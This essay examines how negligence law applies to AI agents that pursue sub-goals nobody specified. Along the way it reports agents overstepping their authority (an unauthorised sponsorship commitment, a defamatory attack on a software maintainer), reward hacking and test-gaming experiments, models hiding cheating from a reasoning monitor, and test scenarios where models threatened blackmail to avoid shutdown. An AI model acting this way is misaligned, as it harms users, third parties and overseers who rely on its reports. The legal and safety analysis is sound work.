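# Negligence standards for AI systems that set their own sub-goals

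## What does negligence law ask of an actor with no single intention?

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. Negligence is a branch of tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, an act or omission that injures someone or damages their property and for which they can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and that judges made much of it case by case. It descends from English law that judges developed the same way.

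An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps to complete a task, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the request into steps, such as choosing a place, finding a hotel and booking flights within the budget. These steps are called unspecified sub-goals because they were not written down by the user, the developer that built the model, or the deployer, the business that put it to work. Most do no damage, and people want agents largely because they can find such steps themselves. But some have led to harm, and an injured person who sues in negligence must then show a failure of care even though no human chose the harmful step and the system may have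 had no intention in any ordinary sense.

The lack of a single intention is the easier part of the problem, because negligence has never required intention. Courts have long held companies and partnerships liable without finding that a single mind directed them.

### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff must ordinarily prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who causes a collision by looking at a phone instead of the road. The motorist owes other road users a duty of reasonable care. Looking at the phone breaches that duty because it falls below the standard of care, the level of conduct against which a court measures the defendant. If the car hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg, the broken leg is the damage.

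To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the collision would not have happened but for the motorist's inattention, and that the inattention was the proximate cause of the injury. The proximate cause rule limits liability to harms sufficiently connected to the breach, typically those the motorist could reasonably have anticipated.

A negligence claim fails if any of its elements is missing. As Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but has not committed the tort, because risky conduct without injury gives nobody a claim. Courts are also less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, than for injury or property damage. A cyclist hit by a motorist does not have to prove that the motorist meant any harm.

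Several other forms of liability are closely related to negligence. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Product liability makes the commercial seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes. Lawyers class it as strict, though Choi observes that most of it now depends on notions of reasonableness. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, legally responsible for wrongs committed by another party acting on its behalf.

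### Why the standard is objective

The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the boundary of his land, close to two cottages in which Vaughan had an interest. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. For five weeks people warned Menlove of the danger. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the haystack down, he replied that "he would chance it". Instead he cut a sort of chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The haystack burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages, which it destroyed.

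The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Their argument had some support, because courts had lately been giving up the prudent-man test for people who accepted bills of exchange, and the trial judge himself had once said he did not understand what the test meant there.

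Chief Justice Tindal rejected the defence. He said a rule that followed each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and so no rule at all, whereas juries had always been able to decide what a prudent man would do. "Always" was a slight overstatement, since he agreed that the case was the first of its kind, and his main authority for the prudent-man rule concerned borrowed and deposited goods. The case was also a poor test of the defence, because Menlove had evidently seen the risk and taken it, and he might well have lost even under the standard his own lawyers proposed.

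Nobody lit the fire in *Vaughan v Menlove*, but Tindal held that Menlove was as much its cause as if he had put a candle to the rick. He compared Menlove to a chemist who leaves together ingredients that are harmless separately but liable to ignite together. Menlove was at fault for setting up a process that could do harm and then leaving it alone.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, supplied the theory in the third lecture of *The Common Law* (1881). He kept the idea of fault but measured it by an external standard, based on what would be blameworthy in a person of ordinary intelligence and prudence. His position fell between two others. The English legal philosopher John Austin had treated negligence as a state of mind and liability as a penalty for personal fault. A rival school held that people act at their peril and must pay for any harm that follows from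 a voluntary act.

Holmes gave two reasons for judging conduct without regard to a person's peculiarities. Courts cannot precisely measure an individual's powers and limitations, and people who live together need "a certain average of conduct" from one another. He imagined a man born hasty and awkward who is always having accidents. Heaven may make allowance for his defects, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless on purpose. If the man testified that he had thought hard about what a prudent person would do and had then done it, a judge would tell the jury to decide on their own view of his conduct, even if it differed from his. The same reasoning protects people with bad motives. Holmes wrote that someone may have as bad a heart as he likes, so long as his conduct stays within the rules.

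Holmes allowed exceptions for incapacities that anyone can recognise. A court does not blame a blind person for failing to see, or a small child for lacking an adult's foresight. Holmes would also have excused pronounced insanity, though modern American courts are generally stricter. These exceptions adjust the standard but keep it objective. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) explains that a blind pedestrian need not look both ways but may have to take other precautions, such as using a guide dog.

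The modern American statement of negligence law is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Under section 7(a), an actor ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care whenever the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Section 3, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. Neither section requires a particular state of mind.

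States disagree about section 7 of the Restatement. Smith (2021) writes in *A Dereliction of Duty* that Iowa adopted the section's approach in 2009 and removed foreseeability (whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a harm of this kind) from the duty element. Steenson (2023) reports in the *Mississippi Law Journal* that other states kept foreseeability in the duty element, and that some expressly rejected the Restatement's position. The disagreement is about which element foreseeability belongs to, and it does not change the objective standard.

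An objective standard can still take account of what a defendant's trade ought to know. Choi applies such a standard to the people who build AI systems. Every modeller, from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert, would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. They would not have to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. But following industry custom would not be a complete defence, since a whole industry can take too few precautions.

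### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make the word "reasonable" precise came from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York Harbor with several others, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours and later invented a story to explain his absence. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, should bear part of the loss.

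Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

B < P × L.

Taken literally, this compares the cost of a precaution with the entire expected loss, and would condemn people for omitting precautions that would hardly have helped. Few precautions bring a risk down to zero. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*, therefore reads P as the difference that the precaution makes to the probability of injury. Pandya's version also covers precautions that make an accident less severe: reasonable care requires a precaution when it costs less than the amount by which it lowers the expected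 cost of accidents. Write P₀ and L₀ for the probability and size of the loss without the precaution, and P₁ and L₁ for the same quantities with it. The test becomes

B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁.

If the precaution changes only the probability, the right-hand side reduces to (P₀ − P₁) × L. Many precautions come in degrees, like the number of smoke detectors in a building. Reasonable care then requires each additional unit whose burden is less than the further reduction in expected loss it brings. The burden B includes the precaution's price and anything else the defendant gives up by taking it, such as profit.

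There is dispute over how closely the formula describes what courts do. *Risk-Utility Analysis*, an article from the University of Arizona's law journal, recounts that courts virtually ignored the formula for two decades and used it only occasionally in the third. Its use revived after Richard Posner, a leading advocate of economic analysis in law, became a federal appeals judge. Judges do not typically present it to juries, and Pandya notes that Hand himself thought the variables hard to estimate. Section 3 of the Restatement lists the same considerations (foreseeable likelihood of harm, foreseeable severity, burden of precautions) but calls them "primary factors", which leaves room for others.

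*Sleight of Hand* accepts that sensible people often weigh the Hand formula's factors when choosing precautions, but denies that this is what due care means. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects on grounds of fairness, because people generally think it unjust to impose a substantial, unaccepted risk on others merely for one's own benefit, even when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Perry (2024), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, objects that the orthodox formula ignores the harm a precaution can itself cause to third parties.

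The objections are good reasons to treat the formula as a way of organising evidence about breach rather than a complete theory of it. It is still very useful when an actor has no clear intention, because none of its terms refers to anyone's state of mind.

### Companies, partnerships and software

The *Anna C* case also shows how courts treat defendants that have no mind of their own. Hand asked what a barge owner should have arranged in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, not what the Conners Company had intended or believed. He held that the company should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. The company therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The Grace Line was liable on a different basis, for the negligence of its employee, a "harbormaster" who had helped to check the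 mooring lines and had done it badly.

Under ordinary negligence law, a firm can be liable in two ways. It is negligent in its own right when its staffing, training, supervision or equipment falls below the standard of care, however many people made the arrangements and whatever each of them was thinking. It is vicariously liable when an employee is negligent on the job or, in a partnership, when a partner is negligent in the ordinary course of the firm's business. In either case, a court does not need to attribute a single intention to the firm.

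Wrongs that do require a state of mind, such as fraud, are harder because a court has to find a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. With software, there may be no such person. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) makes this point about the English law of misrepresentation, which autonomous AI systems unsettle because it traditionally depends on human intention and agency.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a general solution. They start from the same observation that partnerships, associations and corporations lack a single human intention, or any intention at all. They find that courts deal with such actors in two ways, neither of which depends on what the actor had in mind. A court can ascribe an intention, treating the actor as having intended a certain result, or it can impose an external standard, comparing the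 actor's conduct with that of a hypothetical person. Negligence law uses an external standard. So does much of contract law, where a party's intention is what a reasonable observer would take it to be, and so does the law of fiduciaries (people such as trustees who must put a client's interests first), which requires the highest care.

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also propose that where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, it should require reasonableness from the people who design, maintain and implement the program. Where the law already sets a more demanding standard for humans, the same standard should apply when they use AI, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent (in law, someone who acts on behalf of another) with software. Ayres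 and Balkin insist that liability falls on people and companies, never on the program.

Ayres and Balkin's view would change how defamation law applies to AI. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a criminal record for a politician, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in the model. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings, much as one would ask about a defectively designed product.

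The ascription half of the proposal is the less secure one. Ayres and Balkin say that tort law already presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences, but the Restatement comment they cite covers only an actor who *knows* that a result is certain, or substantially certain, and goes ahead anyway. In a shorter version for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Ayres and Balkin do tie the presumption to the actor's knowledge. But it is unclear whose knowledge that would be when the actor is an AI program, and a presumption based on foreseeability alone would treat much carelessness as intention.

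A plaintiff in negligence does not need that presumption. The tort already uses an external standard, so the proposal changes nothing about how it treats mental states, and a court need not decide whether AI systems have something like intentions. Ayres and Balkin add that the court should look at the humans. English lawyers have arrived at much the same starting point. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how existing law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues to cover harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable themselves, so responsibility must fall on others, and English law can generally allocate it without a new regime for AI.

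### Does it matter that software has no liberty?

Ayres and Balkin also argue that software should not benefit from subjective standards, which require proof of what a person actually thought. The best justification for those standards, in their view, is human liberty. People who fear that a court will misjudge them keep quiet, and society loses valuable speech along with the harmful kind. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which requires prosecutors in threat cases to prove a culpable mental state. Ayres and Balkin argue that this justification does not apply to today's AI programs, because they exercise neither personal autonomy nor political liberty and cannot be frightened into silence.

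The weak point is that programs do not pay damages. Ayres and Balkin themselves treat people and companies as the defendants, and fear of liability can change how both behave. A developer that faces a negligence claim over every false sentence about a politician may train its model to refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would also deprive users of true statements about them.

Ayres and Balkin anticipate part of this objection by considering the rights of listeners. They reply that free-speech protection is, in general, equally strong whether one starts from the speaker or the listener, and that nobody excuses a malicious libel because an audience wanted to hear it. That example shows that listeners' interests do not protect malice, but not that those interests are too weak to justify an actual-malice rule instead of a negligence rule. If protection is equally strong from both sides,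 listeners' interests would support the actual-malice rule. Ayres and Balkin also answer that a program has no subjective intentions to test, but this restates the difficulty.

The liberty argument is therefore incomplete for defamation. It matters much less when an agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company's computers while carrying out its task. No one's freedom of speech depends on a subjective standard in those cases, and a human who carelessly did the same damage would face an objective one.

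Ayres and Balkin limit their claim to "the programs that we have today", so it may not hold for future programs. The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. It calls this a potentially radical reform for which current systems may not be advanced enough, but suggests that the discussion may need to start now. Legal personality would change who could be sued, but it would not by itself entitle software to a more lenient negligence standard. Companies have legal personality, and courts still hold them to reasonable care. Menlove was a full legal person, and the court made no allowance for his own best judgment.

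## How does an AI system come to pursue a goal that nobody wrote down?

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. Sub-goals that nobody specified arise inside this loop, and people never read most of them.

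### The agent loop

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The model receives that request along with standing instructions from the developer and the deployer, a list of tools, and perhaps notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. It breaks the task into sub-goals, such as finding the conference dates, searching several airlines and comparing fares. Then it picks a tool for the first sub-goal, and the software runs it.

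The results come back as more text, and the model may revise its sub-goals in response. If the cheapest flight lands after the conference opens, the model may look for one that arrives the night before, and then have to decide whether to book a hotel. The cycle repeats until the model enters the payment details and reports that it has booked a flight. Yao points out that the whole sequence can run without further human input.

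The user writes the task that starts the loop and normally sees the final report. The settings determine what a person sees in between. Many agents display their plans and tool calls as they work, but nobody has to watch. If a person has to approve anything, it is usually a tool call, just before the software runs it.

That checkpoint has changed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked the user by default before every file write and every command. Users could turn these requests off, and many did. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while the most experienced users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, against 5% for new users), so they seem to have moved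 from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval each time.

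Even a user who approves every action an agent takes has not approved the goal behind those actions. A web search for someone's name looks the same whether the agent plans to thank that person or attack them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that agents make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that people delegate to agents precisely to avoid making those decisions themselves.

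### Where the sub-goals come from

An AI system probably acquires unwritten goals most often when it breaks a vague task into steps and has to fill the gaps. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe a user who asks for a report on climate policy. The system might shift the report from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world, because of how it interprets recent scholarship. The user still sets the purpose, but the system keeps revising the sub-goals. Mukherjee and Chang add that this behaviour is partly random and depends on what happened earlier in the interaction, so the same request can produce different sub-goals.

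Breaking a task into sub-goals can cause harm even when every sub-goal serves the task. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an agent's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. A swarm of agents makes it faster by entering default passwords to connect the house to nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. Three months later, the FBI calls the user about it. Milder versions already occur. Anthropic has documented cases in which its models were "overeager", taking initiative in ways the user had not intended.

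Training can also give a model habits that do not serve the user's task at all. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts automatically and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training can strengthen reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not want. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers without solving the problem.

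Penalizing reward hacking does not reliably stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. The monitor worked until they made its verdict part of the training score. Then, under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Vaid also cites several studies in which reward hacking on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

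Drift over a long interaction is a third source of such goals. Everything the agent has already written and read influences its next step, so small shifts can build on one another. In Yao's example, a companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm over many conversations with a vulnerable user who never asked it to. Yao constructed this scenario from allegations in lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, so it illustrates drift well but is weak evidence of how often drift happens.

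Finally, agents that share files or messages influence one another, because each one reads what the others write. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread this way among the OpenAI agents involved in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The foundation cautions, however, that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

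### How common are they in experiments?

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could stay honest by pointing out that the test was wrong, or by handing in a working program and accepting one failure. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to make the faulty test pass.

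When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any teammates' submissions to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was removed from their instructions. The sentence did not permit cheating, which was still explicitly banned. Someone writing such a sentence for a real product would have little reason to think it dangerous, but could discover its effect by testing.

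Teammates had an even larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 still cheated.

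One experiment is relevant to drift. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat worked on a new problem in the same conversation, without seeing teammates' work. On that problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat on the first problem. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the accumulated conversation, which a deployer can clear.

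Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

These figures do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem was impossible to complete honestly, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments are much better evidence about how predictable cheating is. Nobody could have predicted which agent would cheat or exactly what code it would write, but the rate of cheating changed with the instructions,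 the labels, the neighbours and the choice of model, all of which a developer or deployer can vary and measure.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, AI agents found a way to cheat that nobody had planted. Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The agents solved 37 legitimately. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic proof checker that let it pass off a trivial statement as the conjecture, and the swarm passed off the other 34 as solved in 27 minutes. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically put every accepted proof into a shared library, where agents looking for techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

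About 24% of the agents objected. They audited the fake proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheating. A single run cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that an explicit prohibition may fail when the checker rewards breaking it, and that the agents' messages can contain warning signs.

### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. One evening in January, he asked Tasklet, an AI agent made by the startup Shortwave, to arrange the speech, then went to bed, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from March.

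While Heyneman slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least some meetings over coffee. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded, but it had also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not afford it, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

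Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people and negotiate access, and the agent added the promise to pay. This looks like ordinary decomposition, since buying a sponsorship is a well-known way to get on a conference stage. How far the agent departed from its instructions is less clear. According to the newspaper account it went against them, while Yao writes that it went beyond them. A court would want to see the original message to determine whether the agent ignored a spending ban, and so failed to follow an instruction, or spent because nobody mentioned money, and so filled a gap badly.

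Heyneman could have prevented the commitment by setting a spending limit or requiring his approval for any agreement, if the product let him. Shortwave could have built in such a check. Its chief executive, Andrew Lee, told the newspaper that a user might let an agent draft any number of emails but require it to check before sending one. The businessman could also have confirmed the sponsorship with Heyneman before treating it as settled. A negligence claim would face a further difficulty because the loss was purely financial.

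### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept from outside contributors. Because coding agents had flooded the project with poor contributions, matplotlib required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

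The agent responded with a public attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words. According to his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and claimed he had rejected the code because he was insecure and felt threatened.

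The Shamblog later published an anonymous statement from the agent's operator, who had set it up as a kind of social experiment using OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments on its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication.

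The operator had therefore authorised the agent to code, reply and blog without supervision. The agent added the aim of discrediting a person who stood in its way. This may have been partly due to a file describing its personality, which included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right, though also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The attack is partly a case of drift if the agent wrote that line, but a combative response was easier to predict if the operator did.

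A human may have ordered or written the attack. Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The activity record favours the first explanation. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator's account can't be verified. If a human did order the attack, that person specified the goal, and this would be an ordinary case of someone using a tool to defame another person.

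By the operator's own account, the operator was the person best placed to stop it. They could have required the agent to hold its posts for review, but they had set up the blog so that they could read about its work afterwards without getting messages from it. After the post drew criticism, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. No company could switch the agent off, because OpenClaw runs on private computers. The operator had also rotated between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh could do nothing beforehand except accept the code.

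### Unlisted sub-goals and unexpected kinds of sub-goal

Neither Heyneman nor the operator had listed the harmful sub-goal, but that does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable. If it were enough, the people behind an agent would escape liability whenever the agent filled a gap in its instructions, however obvious the danger. In a negligence case, courts have to ask whether a reasonable person would have expected a sub-goal of that *kind*.

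Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that AI systems' failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class, even when particular failures are not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but doubts that it can be used to divide the blame among several parties. Lior's class is also very broad, since anyone who uses an agent can foresee that it might do something unwanted. At the other extreme, nobody could have foreseen a promise of exactly 24,000 francs to a particular Swiss businessman. A useful description lies between the two and refers to what the agent was able to do. For example, an agent that negotiates by text message may promise money, and an agent that publishes unreviewed blog posts about its disputes may say something false about a real person.

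On that description, the makers of a negotiating agent should expect unlisted sub-goals like the Davos commitment. The attack on Shambaugh is harder to judge. He knew of no earlier incident outside a laboratory in which an agent had tried to get its way by damaging someone's reputation. Anthropic had seen models threaten to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down, but only in test scenarios that it called contrived and extremely unlikely. A developer would be expected to know about those tests. That is less clear for a hobbyist, but the hobbyist did not need the tests to see the risk of letting a program publish posts about strangers without anyone reading them first.

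Yao also distinguishes an unauthorised means from a substituted goal. The sponsorship was an unauthorised means, because a chain of ordinary reasoning connects it to the speech Heyneman wanted. The companion chatbot's encouragement of self-harm has no such connection to anything the user asked for, so Yao treats it as a substituted goal. A substituted goal can still be foreseeable, as reward hacking shows. Passing a faulty test by cheating does nothing for a user who wants working code, yet researchers have been writing about this kind of behaviour since at least 2016. Published incidents also change what people can reasonably expect, since an operator who sets up an unsupervised blogging agent today can first read about what happened to Shambaugh.

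## Is the machine judged, or the people behind it?

When an AI agent causes harm, a court can apply the standard of care either to what the system did or to what people did when they built, deployed and instructed it, and this choice can decide the case.

Suppose the manager of an office building uses an AI agent to run the heating and tells it to cut energy costs. One January night the agent switches off an electric cable that keeps a water pipe in the roof from freezing. The pipe bursts and floods the shop next door. A competent human caretaker would have known what the cable was for, so the act falls below the standard of care. Suppose also that the manager had chosen a well-tested product, watched it run for a whole winter, set a minimum temperature for every room, and had no reason to think it would touch the cable. The manager then took reasonable care. The shopkeeper wins against the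 manager if the court judges the agent's act and holds the manager responsible for it, but loses if the court judges the manager's own decisions.

The reverse can also happen. If the manager had given the agent an old plan that marked the cable as disused, a careful caretaker with the same plan might have switched it off too. The agent's act would then be reasonable, and the manager would be careless for supplying the old plan.

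### When an employer pays for an employee's carelessness

When the worker is human, courts already judge both the act and the decisions behind it. Under vicarious liability, which American lawyers often call *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee with care. But the court must first find that the employee did something wrong.

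Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, another summary by the American Law Institute, the scope of the job includes work the employer assigned and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Such conduct is traditionally called a frolic, which Lehman and Phelps, in *Frolic*, define as activity during working hours for the employee's personal purposes only. The employer usually remains liable for a detour, which is a smaller departure such as a delivery driver's stop for lunch. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), California's Supreme Court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault was outside the scope of the job.

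Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that the reasons for vicarious liability apply to AI. It is fair for those who entrust a risky activity to a subordinate to bear the cost when it goes wrong. They are also better able to pay or insure, and the prospect of paying encourages them to choose, train and monitor their agents carefully. The doctrine also protects victims when the employee has no money, which is always the case with an AI system.

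### Can software commit a tort?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the view that, under English law, an AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one, and without a breach there is no tort for which an employer could be liable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that, on the taskforce's analysis, nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI because an AI is not a legal person. An employer would still be vicariously liable for a human employee who used the system carelessly. The taskforce's statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

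*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat agents' actions as their own and impose duties directly on them, without necessarily giving them any rights. The paper argues that agents can work out what a law requires and change their behaviour to comply. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that its user was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

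O'Keefe and colleagues intend human responsibility to remain alongside these duties. Developers, deployers or users would have to ensure that their agents follow the law, and putting a lawless agent to work could itself breach reasonable care. They also suggest that the law might let victims recover purely financial losses caused by an agent's unlawful actions, which ordinary negligence law seldom allows. They do not want to rely on lawsuits alone, because unlawful behaviour may be hard to detect, causation hard to prove and the defendant unable to pay. They would require testing before deployment for agents in sensitive government jobs, where officials are often immune from suit.

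A less drastic alternative is to treat the act as if a human had done it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach, under which "the agent was negligent" is shorthand for "a human who did the same thing would have been negligent". People already reason this way about the King of England. He may be immune from prosecution, but they can still describe his actions as lawful or unlawful.

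O'Keefe prefers actual duties for several reasons. Agents may do things no human could, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memory or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. A law written only for AI could not apply to an imaginary human at all. O'Keefe adds that vicarious liability requires a real tort and therefore a real duty. This point is weaker because, as O'Keefe acknowledges, lawmakers could extend the fiction to vicarious liability.

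A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would do something similar. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human of sound mind done the same thing. Either approach would work for the burst pipe, since human caretakers also switch cables off.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can attribute an AI system's behaviour to the people and businesses behind it without giving the system any legal status. American statutes on electronic commerce already recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" without human review, and the business that deployed the software cannot escape the contract because no human agreed to it. Gervais and Nay would treat harmful conduct similarly, dividing responsibility according to what each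 party controlled. Developers control the training, deployers control the safeguards and access, integrators build the system into a workflow, and users decide how far to rely on it.

This works better for contracts than for negligence. To hold a company to a contract, a court needs only an act that counts as the company's. In negligence, it must also find that someone was careless, so it has to choose whether to judge the act or the human decisions behind it. Gervais and Nay blur that choice when they write that *respondeat superior* treats an agent's conduct as evidence about matters such as the principal's design choices. That is closer to ordinary negligence by the employer. In true vicarious liability, the employer pays even if all its choices were sensible, as the building manager's were.

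### Who would the employer be?

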